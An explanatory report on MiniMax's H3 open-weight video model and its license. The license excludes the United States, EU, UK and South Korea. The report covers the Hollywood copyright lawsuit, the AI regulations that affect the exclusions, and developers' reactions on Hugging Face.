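# Reactions to MiniMax's Exclusion of US, EU, UK and South Korean Users from the H3 License

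## What MiniMax promised and what the H3 license allowed

MiniMax H3 is a video-generation model from MiniMax, an artificial intelligence company in Shanghai. The company launched H3 at the end of July 2026 and within days let the public download its trained parameters. The accompanying MiniMax H3 Community License grants rights worldwide except in the European Union, the United Kingdom, South Korea and the United States. People in those four places could still pay to use H3 on servers that MiniMax or its partners run, but the standard license did not allow them to run the model on their own machines.

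### The model and its standing

MiniMax was founded in 2022 and went public in January 2026. Reuters, in *China's MiniMax releases H3 video model* (2026), counts it among China's "AI tigers", a group of well-funded startups that compete with the country's technology giants and with American labs.

H3 accepts text, images, video and sound, and produces clips of four to 15 seconds with stereo audio. According to the model card, the technical description released with the model, a user can combine up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips in one request, up to 12 files in total. The card also lists 11 languages that MiniMax says characters speak reliably. The model can also edit existing footage and transfer a movement from one clip to another. MiniMax aimed it at commercial work such as advertising, e-commerce and games.

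In early August, Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm that ranks video models by people's votes, placed H3 first for video editing, second for text-to-video and third for image-to-video, according to The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model to top an AI video ranking*. Google's Gemini Omni Flash ranked above H3 for text-to-video, and both Gemini Omni Flash and ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 ranked above it for image-to-video. On one editing table, H3 led the runner-up by 93 points on 4 August and was the only downloadable model in the top seven, according to Atlas Cloud's *MiniMax H3 Commercial Use License*.

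Developers cared about the download because the leading video models had mostly been closed. In its launch post, MiniMax argued that closed models had made video generation slower to improve than language models, and that open weights would help people build customized versions. Someone with the weights can train the model further on a particular character or visual style, keep unreleased footage on their own machines, and generate clips without paying by the second. H3 was also small enough for home use. It has 33 billion parameters, and users who only want to generate video can leave out about 13 billion of them. Atlas Cloud's *MiniMax H3 Open Source Weights* calculated from the file sizes that removing that part and compressing the rest shrank the smallest working set of files from 123.6 to 42.5 gigabytes. The team behind ComfyUI, a program for running image and video models locally, said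 that a graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory could run the model. Atlas Cloud had not tested that figure and warned of long rendering times.

### Open weights, open source and hosted access

A model has open weights when people can download its trained parameters and run them on their own hardware, whatever the license allows. Open source is a stricter term. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition, reserves it for work that anyone may use, study, change and share for any purpose. With a hosted API, the provider keeps the weights, and users pay to send requests over the internet to its servers, which generate the clips.

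H3 has open weights but is not open source, because an open source license must let anyone use the work for any purpose and H3's license excludes four jurisdictions. The license also puts conditions on commercial use and forbids using H3 or its output to improve other AI models. According to Atlas Cloud, MiniMax published neither the training data nor the training recipe. Atlas Cloud considers only the text encoder properly open. The encoder, which turns a written prompt into numbers, comes from Qwen3-VL-32B, a separate model under the permissive Apache 2.0 license.

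MiniMax still used the broader term, "open source". Its list of announcements, *最新发布* ("latest releases"), includes the headline "MiniMax H3 Is Now Open Source". The education company DeepLearning.AI, by contrast, titled its article *Minimax's State-of-the-Art Video Model Is Only Minimally Open*.

### From launch to license

MiniMax teased H3 on 30 July 2026 and launched it on Friday, 31 July, according to *MiniMax H3*, an article by Segmind, another seller of hosted access. Reuters and MiniMax's list of blog posts give the same launch date.

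At launch, H3 was available only as a hosted service, through MiniMax's API, its consumer app Hailuo AI, and outside providers such as Segmind. MiniMax promised the weights "in the coming days, subject to applicable laws and regulations". That condition was the launch post's only hint of a limit, and it named no country. Reuters reported the promise without the condition and said the release would let users download and customize the system. The license took effect on Sunday, 2 August. By the next day, the files were on Hugging Face, the American site where most developers share models, and Atlas Cloud had published a guide to them.

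The download did not contain the whole system. MiniMax describes H3 as three modules that work in sequence:

- H3-Context-IR reads the user's text, images, clips and sounds, works out how they relate to one another and to the video the user wants, and rewrites them as a structured description. It can fill in details that the user left out.
- H3-Base turns that description into video and sound at 768p, meaning 768 pixels on the shorter side.
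- H3-Regenerate-2K feeds the 768p result back into the model along with the original material, and generates the clip again at 2K resolution. This recovers fine detail and small lettering that ordinary upscaling has to guess at.

MiniMax released only H3-Base. It kept H3-Context-IR on its servers because that module depends on several other hosted models and services, and said it would release the 2K module "once it is ready". Both remained available through the API, and MiniMax published prompting instructions for building a substitute for H3-Context-IR. The H3-Base weights were also distilled, meaning MiniMax had trained them to reproduce the original's results with less computation. According to *MiniMax commercial licensing* (2026), a help page from Comfy, the company behind ComfyUI, the undistilled weights are available only to customers on the top paid tier. Even developers covered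 by the license, such as those in Brazil or Japan, therefore got a less complete system than the one behind MiniMax's 2K demonstrations.

### The terms

Atlas Cloud's two articles go through the license clause by clause. The company sells hosted access to H3, so it benefits when readers decide that the weights are too risky, and it overstates the burden of self-hosting at least once. It illustrates what self-hosting entails with a video frame stamped with the model's name and an "AI-generated" badge, but later in the same article it concedes that the license only encourages those marks. Its quotations are more trustworthy than its framing, and the central clause can be checked independently.

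That clause defines "territory." Section I.5 names the four excluded places, and section I.3 grants rights everywhere else. Shinku, a Hugging Face user, posted the definition word for word in *People in the United States of America can't use this model*, and it matches Atlas Cloud's quotation. MiniMax's *Q&A About License* confirms the same four exclusions.

Section V.4 applies the exclusion to H3's outputs as well as the model. As Atlas Cloud quotes it, a licensee may not "use, reproduce, modify, distribute, or display" H3 or its outputs outside the permitted territory. In Atlas Cloud's example, someone who lawfully renders an advertisement in Singapore breaks the license by running it in Berlin. Two users on MiniMax's discussion page read the license the same way, and MiniMax's replies there did not correct them. Taken literally, the clause is very broad, since a clip on a public website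 is on display in all four excluded territories.

It is less clear how MiniMax could enforce this. Under section VI.4, the company "claims no rights over the Outputs you generate". If so, its complaint about the Berlin advertisement would be against the licensee for breaking the agreement, and it would have little basis for a claim against a German broadcaster that never accepted the license. No court has interpreted these terms, and the agreement sends disputes to Hong Kong's courts under Hong Kong law.

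Inside the permitted territory, commercial use is free until a licensee's commercial products and services bring in more than US$20 million a year. Above that, Section IV.1 requires "a separate, prior written authorization from MiniMax", however little of the revenue comes from H3. The Decoder reports the same figure but describes the clause as a ban on commercial use by larger companies, when it requires them to get authorization first.

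Comfy's later guidance does not match this threshold. Comfy became MiniMax's official reseller of commercial licenses at the end of August, and on its help page it tells anyone who runs H3 locally for business or client work to buy one. It mentions no exemption for small firms using H3, although it confirms on the same page that MiniMax's music model is free for companies with revenue below US$20 million. Users of the weights accept the community license, so its US$20 million threshold ought to prevail, but a small studio that read only Comfy's page would conclude that it had to pay.

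Under the lighter attribution duty in Section IV.2, a business must show the name "MiniMax H3" prominently on the user interface of a product or service that uses the model. Atlas Cloud says that, in its own interpretation, the name must appear in the app or on the website but need not appear in each finished video.

Businesses that build services on H3 must also bind their own users to the license's restrictions, build and periodically review safeguards against abuse, provide a way to report it, and suspend repeat violators. A licensee owns any model it makes by fine-tuning, compressing or otherwise changing the H3 weights, but the territorial limits still apply to that model.

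The license also leaves legal risk with the user. Section VI.4 makes licensees entirely responsible for their outputs. Section VI.3 requires them to defend and indemnify MiniMax (cover its costs) if their use of the model leads a third party to bring a claim. MiniMax provides the weights as is, without promising that they don't infringe anyone's rights. Atlas Cloud is the only source for the wording of VI.3 and VI.4, and these are the clauses that best serve its sales pitch. But such terms are common in licenses for free software and models, so its account is plausible.

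Atlas Cloud contrasts this with MiniMax's API terms, under which MiniMax promises to defend customers against patent and copyright claims. That promise has five conditions, does not cover trademarks or people's likenesses, and applies only to MiniMax's own API. Someone who buys access from another provider, including Atlas Cloud, has whatever protection that provider's contract offers.

Section II of the license lets people in the excluded territories ask MiniMax for a separate license. In its Q&A, MiniMax says it may authorize an organization after reviewing the planned deployment and confirming that suitable safeguards are in place.

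### Four users under the license

The standard license does not allow a hobbyist in Germany to run H3 at home, because the territorial clause makes no exception for private or unpaid use. ComfyUI Wiki's *Comfy Is Now the Official Reseller of MiniMax H3 Commercial Licenses* (2026) tells non-commercial users that the weights remain free to download and run locally, but this is wrong for users in the excluded territories unless they have a separate license. The obstacle is legal, and a commenter on MiniMax's discussion page pointed out that nothing actually stops people in those territories from downloading the files.

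The hobbyist can apply for permission, and this may be easy. MiniMax's developer relations lead told one applicant that "apply will auto get access", and advised people without a company to enter "Personal/None" in the company name box. Automatic approval seems inconsistent with the review of safeguards that the Q&A describes. If approval is automatic, a German hobbyist only has to fill in a form, but a private individual may have few "compliance controls" to show if MiniMax does check.

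The license bars a laboratory in the United States from running the H3 weights and from displaying H3 clips alongside its research. A colleague in Singapore could run the model, but section V.4 would still bar the colleague from distributing or displaying the clips in the United States. A user asked MiniMax whether people in the excluded territories need a formal license "just to post research outputs", and why the application form was on an outside website. MiniMax's reply addressed only the website. The laboratory's safe choices are to obtain a separate license that expressly covers publication, or to generate the clips through a hosted API, where the community license does not apply.

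A Japanese firm that runs H3 on its own servers and earns US$30 million a year from the resulting product would be inside the permitted territory but over the revenue threshold, so it would need MiniMax's written authorization before going ahead. It would also have to put the model's name on its interface and pass the license's restrictions on to its customers. Authorization under the revenue clause would not by itself lift the territorial limit. If the firm had customers in Seoul or Los Angeles, it would have to either keep H3's output from them or negotiate terms that also cover those markets. A Japanese competitor with US$10 million in revenue would not need the authorization, but the same territorial limit would apply.

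A South Korean firm that uses only the hosted API never receives the weights, so it never accepts the community license. The license's territorial exclusion, revenue threshold and requirement to display the model's name therefore do not apply to it, even though South Korea is on the list of excluded countries. Its contract with the API provider applies instead. MiniMax's platform terms let customers own what they generate but allow MiniMax to use their inputs and results to develop its services, which might concern an advertising agency working on an unannounced product.

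If the firm followed MiniMax's recommended method for 2K video, it would run H3-Base on its own machines and call the API for the other two modules. Running H3-Base locally would bring the firm under the community license, and so under the exclusion.

### Earlier territorial exclusions

Tencent had already released its video model HunyuanVideo in December 2024 under a license that excludes the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea, three of the four places on MiniMax's list. Tencent's license forbids people to use, reproduce, modify, distribute or display the model or its outputs outside the permitted territory, with the same verbs in the same order as section V.4 of the H3 license. It also contains the same ban on using outputs to improve other AI models. The clause on outputs, which looks startling in H3's license, was therefore at least 20 months old. MiniMax's lawyers very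 likely worked from Tencent's text or from a common template.

Meta took a narrower approach in September 2024 with Llama 3.2. It did not license the models that could interpret images to individuals living in the European Union or companies with their principal place of business there. Meta's restriction depended on where the licensee was based, while Tencent's and MiniMax's depend on where the model is used. Meta also exempted end users of products that contained the models, so a person in Berlin could use an American app that ran on them. The H3 license terms that Atlas Cloud quotes contain no such exemption.

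MiniMax excluded the United States, which neither Tencent nor Meta had done. It is unclear whether H3 was the first open-weight model to do so. Shinku guessed that it was "probably the first", but nobody in the discussion checked this against other licenses. Shinku also wondered how an American site could host a model that Americans may not use. The likely explanation is that MiniMax uploaded the files itself and, as their owner, can let Hugging Face store them without giving visitors any right to run them.

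MiniMax was still prepared to meet European requirements for another model, so the exclusion was not a general retreat from Western markets either. On 22 July, nine days before the launch of H3, MiniMax (2026) updated the summary of training data that the European Union's AI Act requires for M3, its model for language and images. The filing lists 1 June 2026 as the date M3 entered the EU market and Nanonoble Pte. Ltd., which also grants the H3 license, as the provider. MiniMax attributed its decision to treat H3 differently and withhold the weights to the particular legal position of video, including a copyright suit that Hollywood studios had brought against it in the United States.

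## MiniMax's explanation: a Hollywood lawsuit and unsettled rules for video

MiniMax explained the exclusions in a question-and-answer document posted with the H3 weights on Hugging Face. Ryan Lee, the company's head of developer relations, gave a shorter version on Hugging Face and X. MiniMax said it excluded the United States mainly because Hollywood studios were suing it over generated video, and the EU, the UK and South Korea because their rules on such video were still changing.

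### The company's reasons

The two versions give slightly different reasons for excluding the United States. In the Q&A, MiniMax first said that American AI regulation is changing quickly, then mentioned the lawsuit. Lee cited only the lawsuit, writing that the exclusion "stems from our ongoing generative video copyright litigation". On X, Lee added that Americans could still apply to MiniMax for a license if they committed to controls that met US law.

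The Q&A is vaguer about the other three places. MiniMax says that video models face more complicated rules than text or code models, citing likeness, copyright, content safety and responsible deployment. The only law it names is the EU's AI Act. For the UK and South Korea, it mentions only "similar regulatory uncertainties".

MiniMax says it could either wait for clear rules everywhere or release the weights immediately in a limited territory. It chose the early release and described the exclusion as "not yet" rather than "not ever". It promised to keep reviewing the law, keep the API open worldwide, announce license changes openly and listen to affected developers. It gave no date for lifting the exclusion and named no ruling or regulation that would lead it to do so.

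### Why the API stayed open

MiniMax also had to explain why people in the excluded territories could still pay to use the same model. It answered that it can control how the model is used on its own servers. There, the company can reject a prompt, screen the finished clip or close an account. MiniMax lists protections for minors, copyright measures, content controls and legal compliance among the safeguards it can enforce this way. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run them without any of these checks, train the model on new material and pass the result to others.

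The technical part of this argument is sound. The creator of an uncensored version of LTX 2.3, another video model, asked on MiniMax's discussion page about making an uncensored version of H3 and hosting it on a website.

But a developer in Brazil or Japan, where MiniMax did release the weights, can remove a filter as easily as one in Germany. The loss of control can explain the choice of countries only if the law in the excluded territories makes MiniMax responsible for what happens afterwards, or might soon do so.

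Also, a company that can enforce safeguards may not do so. In one of MiniMax's official H3 demo clips, the model drew a well-known sportswear company's logo on a web page. According to Atlas Cloud, the prompt named the company's site as a style reference and came with a photograph of a shoe, but did not ask for the logo. Logos are a matter for trademark law, though, and the demo may not have gone through the public API's filters. In their suit, the studios make much more serious allegations about MiniMax's hosted service.

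### The studios' lawsuit

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued on 16 September 2025 in the federal court for the Central District of California. The suit concerns Hailuo AI, MiniMax's consumer app for generating images and video, as it existed almost a year before H3. The defendants include Nanonoble, the Singapore company that collects payments for Hailuo. Nanonoble also grants the H3 license, so it was already a defendant in a US court when it excluded US users from that license.

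Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) alleges that MiniMax infringed the studios' copyrights by copying their films and programs to develop and train its Hailuo service, and then by making further unlawful copies whenever Hailuo produced their characters. In one example, a subscriber types a simple request for Darth Vader and receives a downloadable video of the character with MiniMax's branding.

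The studios also accuse MiniMax of secondary infringement, meaning that it encouraged or helped others to infringe. This claim is a fallback in case MiniMax argues that its subscribers are the real infringers because they choose the prompts. As evidence, the studios point to MiniMax's advertisements on Instagram and WeChat, which featured Superman, the Joker and the Minions, and to a public gallery that displayed users' videos with their prompts.

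Much of the complaint concerns safeguards. Hailuo already blocked requests for violence or nudity and, by default, rewrote users' prompts before generating anything. The studios argue that MiniMax could have used similar controls to block their characters, as some competitors did, but chose not to. Their lawyers sent MiniMax a list of characters on 27 August 2025 and, they say, received no substantive reply.

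The studios want damages and MiniMax's profits or, if they prefer, statutory damages of up to $150,000 for each work infringed. They also want an injunction, which Communications Daily's *Studios Sue Chinese AI Firm MiniMax Alleging Copyright Violations* (2025) describes as an order barring MiniMax from offering Hailuo without copyright protection measures.

In April 2026 Nanonoble asked the court to dismiss the case. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *In MiniMax suit, Nanoble moves to dismiss Disney’s copyright claims* (2026), a post on a blog that follows AI copyright cases, sets out its main arguments. Nanonoble denied that the court had jurisdiction over it and said the training took place outside the United States, beyond the reach of American copyright law. It also objected that the studios relied mainly on 52 videos their own lawyers had generated, arguing that owners cannot infringe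 their own copyright. It cited a recent Supreme Court decision involving the internet provider Cox that made it harder to hold a company liable for its customers' infringement.

The defendants pressed two of these points in May. According to MLex's *MiniMax, Nanonoble push for dismissal of studios' US copyright case* (2026), they said the studios had identified no scraping, copying or model development in the United States, and that users select the content of each output.

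Judge Stanley Blumenfeld Jr. rejected the motions on 22 May. (Atlas Cloud gives the date as 26 May, but MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026) reported the ruling on the 22nd.) The law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) summarizes the reasoning. The judge found that the Shanghai defendant had enough of a connection with the United States because it had applied to register MINIMAX as a trademark there. He accepted that dozens of the characters were distinctive enough for copyright to protect them in their own right. He also found that the lawyers' samples plausibly showed that Hailuo "readily produces infringing images when prompted", and that the advertisements were enough to support the claim of secondary infringement. Both the training claim and the output claim survived, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World noted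 in *Judge Blumenfeld Jr. rejects motions to dismiss of Shanghai Xiyu Jizki Tech* (2026).

The ruling did not decide whether MiniMax had infringed anything. On a motion to dismiss, a judge takes the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true and asks whether they would amount to a valid claim. The judge also resolved conflicting evidence on jurisdiction in the studios' favor for the time being. *中 미니맥스, 최신 영상 AI 모델 'H3' 韓·美·EU 사용 제한* (박, 2026), a 5 August article on the Korean news site iNews24, described the case as proceeding on its merits.

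### What the exclusion could do for MiniMax in court

Loeb & Loeb's commentary on the case and *AI Back in Court* (Kastner, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) both predate MiniMax's release of H3, so neither discusses the license. Its effect on MiniMax's liability has to be inferred from the claims and the ruling.

The exclusion clause does almost nothing to limit MiniMax's liability for past training. If MiniMax copied the studios' films unlawfully, it did so before it wrote the license, and the studios are not parties to it. The clause also does not remove MiniMax from the American court's jurisdiction, which the judge based on a trademark application. IPWatchdog's *Disney and Others Allege Chinese AI Company’s Copyright Infringement is ‘Willful’* (2025) quotes a joint statement in which the studios said they would pursue infringers "wherever they may be based".

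The clause may help slightly more with MiniMax's argument that nothing relevant happened in the United States. If MiniMax licensed the weights to Americans, the studios could say it was distributing the product of its training in the United States. Whether that would count as distributing copies of films is contested, because a model's parameters do not store films the way a disc does. MiniMax also weakened its argument by putting the files on an American company's website, where Americans could download them.

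Future copies are a harder case. Suppose an American ignores the license, runs H3 at home and posts a clip of Spider-Man. The studios could sue that person, and the license would not stop them from suing MiniMax as well. MiniMax would have to argue that it neither made the clip nor encouraged it. In the Cox case, the Supreme Court held that a company is not liable merely because it keeps serving customers it knows are infringing; it must have intended the infringement, for instance by inducing it. The exclusion would help MiniMax here, because a written ban on American use is some evidence that it did not invite Americans to use the weights.

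A court would weigh that evidence against MiniMax's conduct. Judge Blumenfeld let the secondary claim proceed because of how MiniMax had advertised Hailuo. A ban would carry less weight if the company promoted H3 with famous characters or approved every American who applied, and MiniMax would have trouble explaining Lee's remark that approval was automatic. The license's indemnity clause would not help much either, since few hobbyists could pay for a dispute with Disney.

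The exclusion might also limit the damages MiniMax owes if it loses. The $150,000 maximum applies to willful infringement, and the studios already accuse MiniMax of ignoring their warning letter. If MiniMax had given Americans an unfiltered video model ten weeks after losing its motion to dismiss, the studios would have had more evidence for that accusation.

The injunction gives MiniMax its best reason for treating the API and the weights differently. If the court ordered it to block the studios' characters, MiniMax could add a filter to its servers and go on selling access, but it could not filter or recall copies of H3 already on Americans' computers. Neither Lee nor the Q&A makes this point about a court order, but it fits their argument about control.

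The hosted service carries legal risk too. The studios sued over a hosted service, alleging that MiniMax had the means to control it and did not use them to protect copyright. MiniMax kept selling that kind of product while it withheld the downloadable version, which the suit did not mention. Revenue is probably part of the reason. American customers pay for the API, whereas a free download brings in nothing directly and would let some of them stop paying. MiniMax did not mention revenue in its explanation, and it could want to keep selling while also having a real fear of releasing weights that it cannot recall.

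### The rules on generated video in August 2026

The H3 license took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day that important parts of the EU's AI Act began to apply. From that date the European Commission could fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 50 of the Act also began to require providers of video-generation systems to mark the output as artificial in a form that software can detect, and people who use such systems to make deepfakes to disclose it. An amendment gave systems already on the market a few more months to add the marking. MiniMax was therefore right that enforcement had begun and that companies were still working out the practical requirements.

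The marking rule is a plausible reason for caution about releasing the weights. MiniMax can mark every clip that leaves its servers, but a user who runs H3 on their own computer can disable the marking step, and the H3 license only encourages users to identify clips as AI-generated. It was also unclear whether MiniMax would have to comply, because Article 50 places the duty on the provider of a complete AI system, which might be the business that builds an app on H3.

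Other European duties fit the explanation less well. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, the rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. They require providers to publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Under the Commission's guidelines, a text-to-video model can count as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. Without H3's training recipe, outsiders cannot check whether it passed that threshold. But if H3 does count as general-purpose, withholding the weights would not have spared MiniMax these duties, because selling access through an API also places a model on the EU market.

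MiniMax had already accepted those duties for M3, its language model. *M3-the Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) names Prighter GmbH as MiniMax's representative in the EU, reports training on more than a million hours of video, and has a box ticked to say that the company has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. MiniMax's *Terms & Policy* says the company publishes the summary to support customers who want to deploy its models in the EU. MiniMax could evidently manage the paperwork on training data, including video. However, M3 produces only text, so it cannot put a real person's face into a false scene.

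South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. A business that offers generative AI must tell users that they are using it, label its output, and put a clear notice on realistic fakes. The Act also applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market, and large foreign operators must appoint a local representative. As in the EU, a company can guarantee labelling more easily when the model runs on its own servers. But the Act alone is a weak reason to withhold a model from the whole country, because the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly US$20,000) and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

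The United Kingdom had no general AI statute. Its most relevant legal uncertainty was over copyright, and it could affect downloads more than APIs. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the photo agency Getty argued that an image model trained abroad was an "infringing copy", so importing it into the UK was unlawful. The High Court rejected this in November 2025 because the model's parameters did not contain copies of Getty's pictures, but it let Getty appeal. If a higher court accepted Getty's argument, supplying downloadable weights to people in Britain could infringe copyright. Offering the model through an API on foreign servers would carry less risk, since nobody would be importing it. MiniMax did not cite the case, though it supports the company's distinction between APIs and downloads better than anything in the Q&A.

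British law on likeness was also changing. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it a crime to create an intimate image of an adult without consent. The offense applies mainly to the person who makes the image.

Besides the lawsuit, another legal risk in the United States was California's AI Transparency Act, which was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, the day of the H3 license. The Act requires makers of generators with more than a million monthly users to embed a hidden mark in generated images, video and audio, and to bind their licensees to keep that mark working. If MiniMax is large enough for the Act to apply, a license that only encourages labels would probably not comply. Neither Lee nor the Q&A mentions the Act.

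These rules show that MiniMax's legal concerns had some basis, but they do not fully explain which places it excluded. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and the H3 license covers China. MiniMax could reply that it knows the Chinese rules well and that they are settled. It would have a harder time explaining why Korea's modest fines justified excluding the country on legal grounds alone.

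### The choice of countries and the promise of "not yet"

MiniMax may have copied the exclusions of the EU, the UK and South Korea from an earlier license, which Tencent wrote more than a year before South Korea's Act took effect. If so, MiniMax may not have chosen those places after studying their rules on video. MiniMax added only the United States, where studios were suing it, so the lawsuit is the best-supported part of its explanation.

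Tencent's example also gives a reason to doubt that "not yet" meant soon. *Open Weight AI Model Licenses*, by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, reports that Tencent's current Hunyuan license still excludes the same three places. AI regulation is rarely final, and a copyright case that has only just survived a motion to dismiss can take years to resolve.

Separate licenses could let people in the excluded territories use the weights sooner, and how MiniMax handles applications would help show how far its concern was about safety. Carefully reviewing each applicant's safeguards, as the Q&A describes, would restore some of the control the company loses when it releases weights. Automatic approval would give it only a record of who had applied and what they had promised.

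By September, Comfy was offering commercial licenses for H3 "globally". According to its help page, each tier has a user limit, and buyers may not resell the model or offer it as a hosted service. The page lists no safeguards that a buyer in an excluded territory must have, though MiniMax may check for them later in the process. The published restrictions on buyers protect MiniMax's hosted business more clearly than they protect the studios' characters or anyone's likeness.

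## Developers' objections in the first days of August

Americans were complaining about the exclusion by 3 August, the day after the license took effect. That evening the Chinese technology outlet Kuai Keji (2026) reported their complaints in *国产大模型MiniMax H3禁止美国人使用* ("Chinese model MiniMax H3 bars Americans"), along with a reply on X in which Ryan Lee blamed the Hollywood lawsuit. More detailed objections appeared on Hugging Face in *Any License Question Ask here!*, MiniMax's thread for license questions.

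Only about half a dozen users posted in that thread in its first days, and people who comment on a model's license may not be typical of those who download it, so their comments cannot show how developers in general felt. But most of the comments are specific enough to check against the license and MiniMax's answers.

Some of the complaints may have rested on a misunderstanding. According to Kuai Keji, Americans said they could not download H3. The Chinese trade site CBINews (2026) also reported on 4 August that normal downloads had stopped working for some users, in *由于版权问题，MiniMax H3被迫取消欧美地区开源* ("Copyright problems force MiniMax H3 to cancel open-source release in Europe and America"). Neither article quotes an error message or names anyone who tried. Since nothing else suggests that MiniMax blocked downloads, some people most likely read that Americans "can't use" H3 and mistook a legal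 ban for a technical block.

### Promoted as open, then restricted

A user called Slyrox made the fullest objection. Slyrox thanked MiniMax for its transparency, then asked why the company had built "so much hype" around open weights without announcing the restrictions first. Slyrox wrote that the excluded territories contained a substantial part of the community MiniMax had been trying to attract, and that weights are "not meaningfully open" if many of those developers cannot legally use them.

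MiniMax had been seeking developers' support. In a July post on Hugging Face, it announced that it had raised $2 billion and that its chief executive would set aside 1% of the company's equity, from personal holdings, to support "the global open-source AI community" over four years. The company also promised "continuous open model releases". On 31 July, when neither H3's weights nor its license was available, the newsletter TLDR AI (2026) described it as "an open model".

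MiniMax did say in its launch post that the release would be "subject to applicable laws and regulations", but few readers would have guessed from that phrase that the license would exclude the United States. MiniMax already knew about the legal problems it later cited, since the studios' lawsuit was ten months old and the August date for enforcing the EU's AI Act had been public for two years. Its lawyers may still have been deciding which countries the license would cover when the post went out, but the company could have warned developers that it might exclude some.

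MiniMax does not answer this objection in its Q&A. It explains why it limited the release, but not why it kept quiet about the limits at launch. Slyrox also asked for a realistic timeline for removing the limits, and Lee replied without giving one.

### Research outputs

MiniMax did not answer the user who asked whether people in the excluded territories needed a formal license just to post research outputs.

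Slyrox had also read the license as covering outputs, and its wording supports them both. Atlas Cloud noted that most coverage of the license went no further than the list of countries, so many people probably missed the clause on outputs. That clause may matter more to researchers than the ban on running the model, because papers and project pages on video generation normally include sample clips that anyone in London or Seoul can open.

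MiniMax seems unlikely to pursue an academic over a few sample clips, and it could have settled the question with one sentence in the thread. Because it didn't, a cautious university lawyer has only the text of the license to rely on.

### The application form

The commenter also asked why the application form was on Feishu, ByteDance's office software, instead of Hugging Face or MiniMax's own site. The commenter did not explain the concern, but people have good reason to hesitate before entering a company's legal details on an unfamiliar domain. ByteDance also makes Seedance, one of H3's main rivals, so MiniMax was asking applicants to describe their business through a competitor's product. MiniMax replied that it "will use MiniMax domain very soon".

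Slyrox had a different problem because the form required the full legal name of the applicant's company. Slyrox asked what a hobbyist without a company should enter so that MiniMax would correctly issue the authorization "to the individual as a natural person". Lee's advice to write "Personal/None" lets an applicant complete the field, but it doesn't settle Slyrox's main concern, which was whether the resulting license would name the person it was meant to cover.

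MiniMax seems to have designed the process for companies. In the Q&A, it explains how "organizations" can apply and does not mention individuals. But Lee's longer statement in the thread refers to "persons", which would include hobbyists.

### "Apply will auto get access"

Slyrox had also asked what an individual would need to demonstrate to receive a license. Lee answered that "apply will auto get access" and linked to the form. MiniMax had now described the approval process in three ways:

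- In the Q&A, it says it reviews the planned deployment and confirms that the applicant has implemented suitable safeguards. It then "may authorize usage".
- In his statement in the thread, Lee says MiniMax will grant licenses to applicants who commit to safeguards that meet local law.
- In his reply to Slyrox, Lee says that anyone who applies gets access automatically.

The Q&A requires safeguards to be in place already and leaves the decision to MiniMax. Lee's statement requires only a promise, and his reply to Slyrox mentions no requirement at all. MiniMax did not answer another commenter who had already questioned relying on promises, asking "how would they verify they wouldn't 'misuse' it?"

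Lee's two comments are compatible if the form contains the promise. An applicant would agree to the conditions, submit the form and receive a license without anyone at MiniMax assessing the application. In that case the Q&A is wrong about the review. Alternatively, since Lee was answering a question about individuals, he may have been describing only how MiniMax treats hobbyists, while companies go through the full process. He may also have overstated his point in a quick reply.

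MiniMax kept to its strict account in the press. On 5 August, 박, relaying a *South China Morning Post* report, wrote that MiniMax would consider an applicant's purpose, deployment method, compliance arrangements and safeguards before deciding whether to approve the application. None of these statements shows how MiniMax handled the applications it received. A list of approvals and refusals would settle this, as would an account from a rejected applicant.

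Lee's version is more believable for hobbyists, because the Q&A's standard makes little sense for them. A person running H3 on a home graphics card has no compliance department and no service to monitor. MiniMax would have to refuse almost all hobbyists if it applied its written test seriously, or approve them more or less automatically if it wanted to let them in.

Automatic approval would be good news for hobbyists but would weaken MiniMax's claim in the Q&A that authorized deployments let it "ensure" responsible use, because approval without review cannot ensure that. The exclusion would then be a registration requirement for individuals and a real barrier only for the companies MiniMax chose to examine.

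### Whether anyone would obey

The commenter who asked about verification also predicted that "only companies will comply not to risk it". Another user wrote only "Too bad I can't read", apparently joking that they would ignore the license.

MiniMax did not reply to this objection either. It says it is withholding the weights because it would lose control over them. That loss of control also makes the exclusion hard to enforce, because MiniMax cannot see who has downloaded a copy from another user or what they do with it at home.

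The prediction about companies is plausible. A business has customers and investors who may ask about its licenses, and enough money to be worth suing. A private user who keeps the clips at home is very unlikely to be noticed. The exclusion therefore most affects businesses and universities, which are also the users most likely to follow rules on copyright and labelling. A clause about territory is unlikely to deter someone who wants to make abusive videos.

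The clause can still discourage businesses in the excluded territories from building services on the weights, and it may help MiniMax in court. But neither benefit does much to prevent the misuse the company describes in its Q&A.

### Thanks and offers of help

The thread was mostly friendly. Slyrox and the commenter who asked about research outputs both began with praise. Another user offered to help Lee with anything from writing code that runs the model to collecting data and managing training. Shinku, who was not American, had asked only out of curiosity how an American site could host a model that Americans may not use. Shinku was satisfied when someone posted a link to the Q&A, and closed the discussion.

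The main argument in MiniMax's favor, which the company makes in its Q&A, is that a restricted release is better than none. Some users had accepted similar reasoning in April, when MiniMax released its M2.7 language model under an unpopular license. One wrote on MiniMax's page for the model that "any step that gets AI closer to being locally accessible is a win".

The argument for releasing H3 before the laws were clearer is strong for a developer in Brazil or Japan, because waiting would have delayed their access without helping anyone else. It is weaker for a studio in Germany, which got no new rights from the standard license, though even the studio gained something if MiniMax really did grant separate licenses readily. The argument also does not justify the poor communication, because MiniMax could have announced the limits two days earlier without changing the weights or the terms.

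### Whether H3 deserved the name "open"

On 14 August, DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, The Batch, covered H3 in its issue *The AI Engineering Skills Map* (2026). The issue called the model "only minimally open" because of the application requirement and because MiniMax had kept key components proprietary. The editors still considered H3 a match for Google's much more expensive competitor and welcomed the chance to see how a leading video model works.

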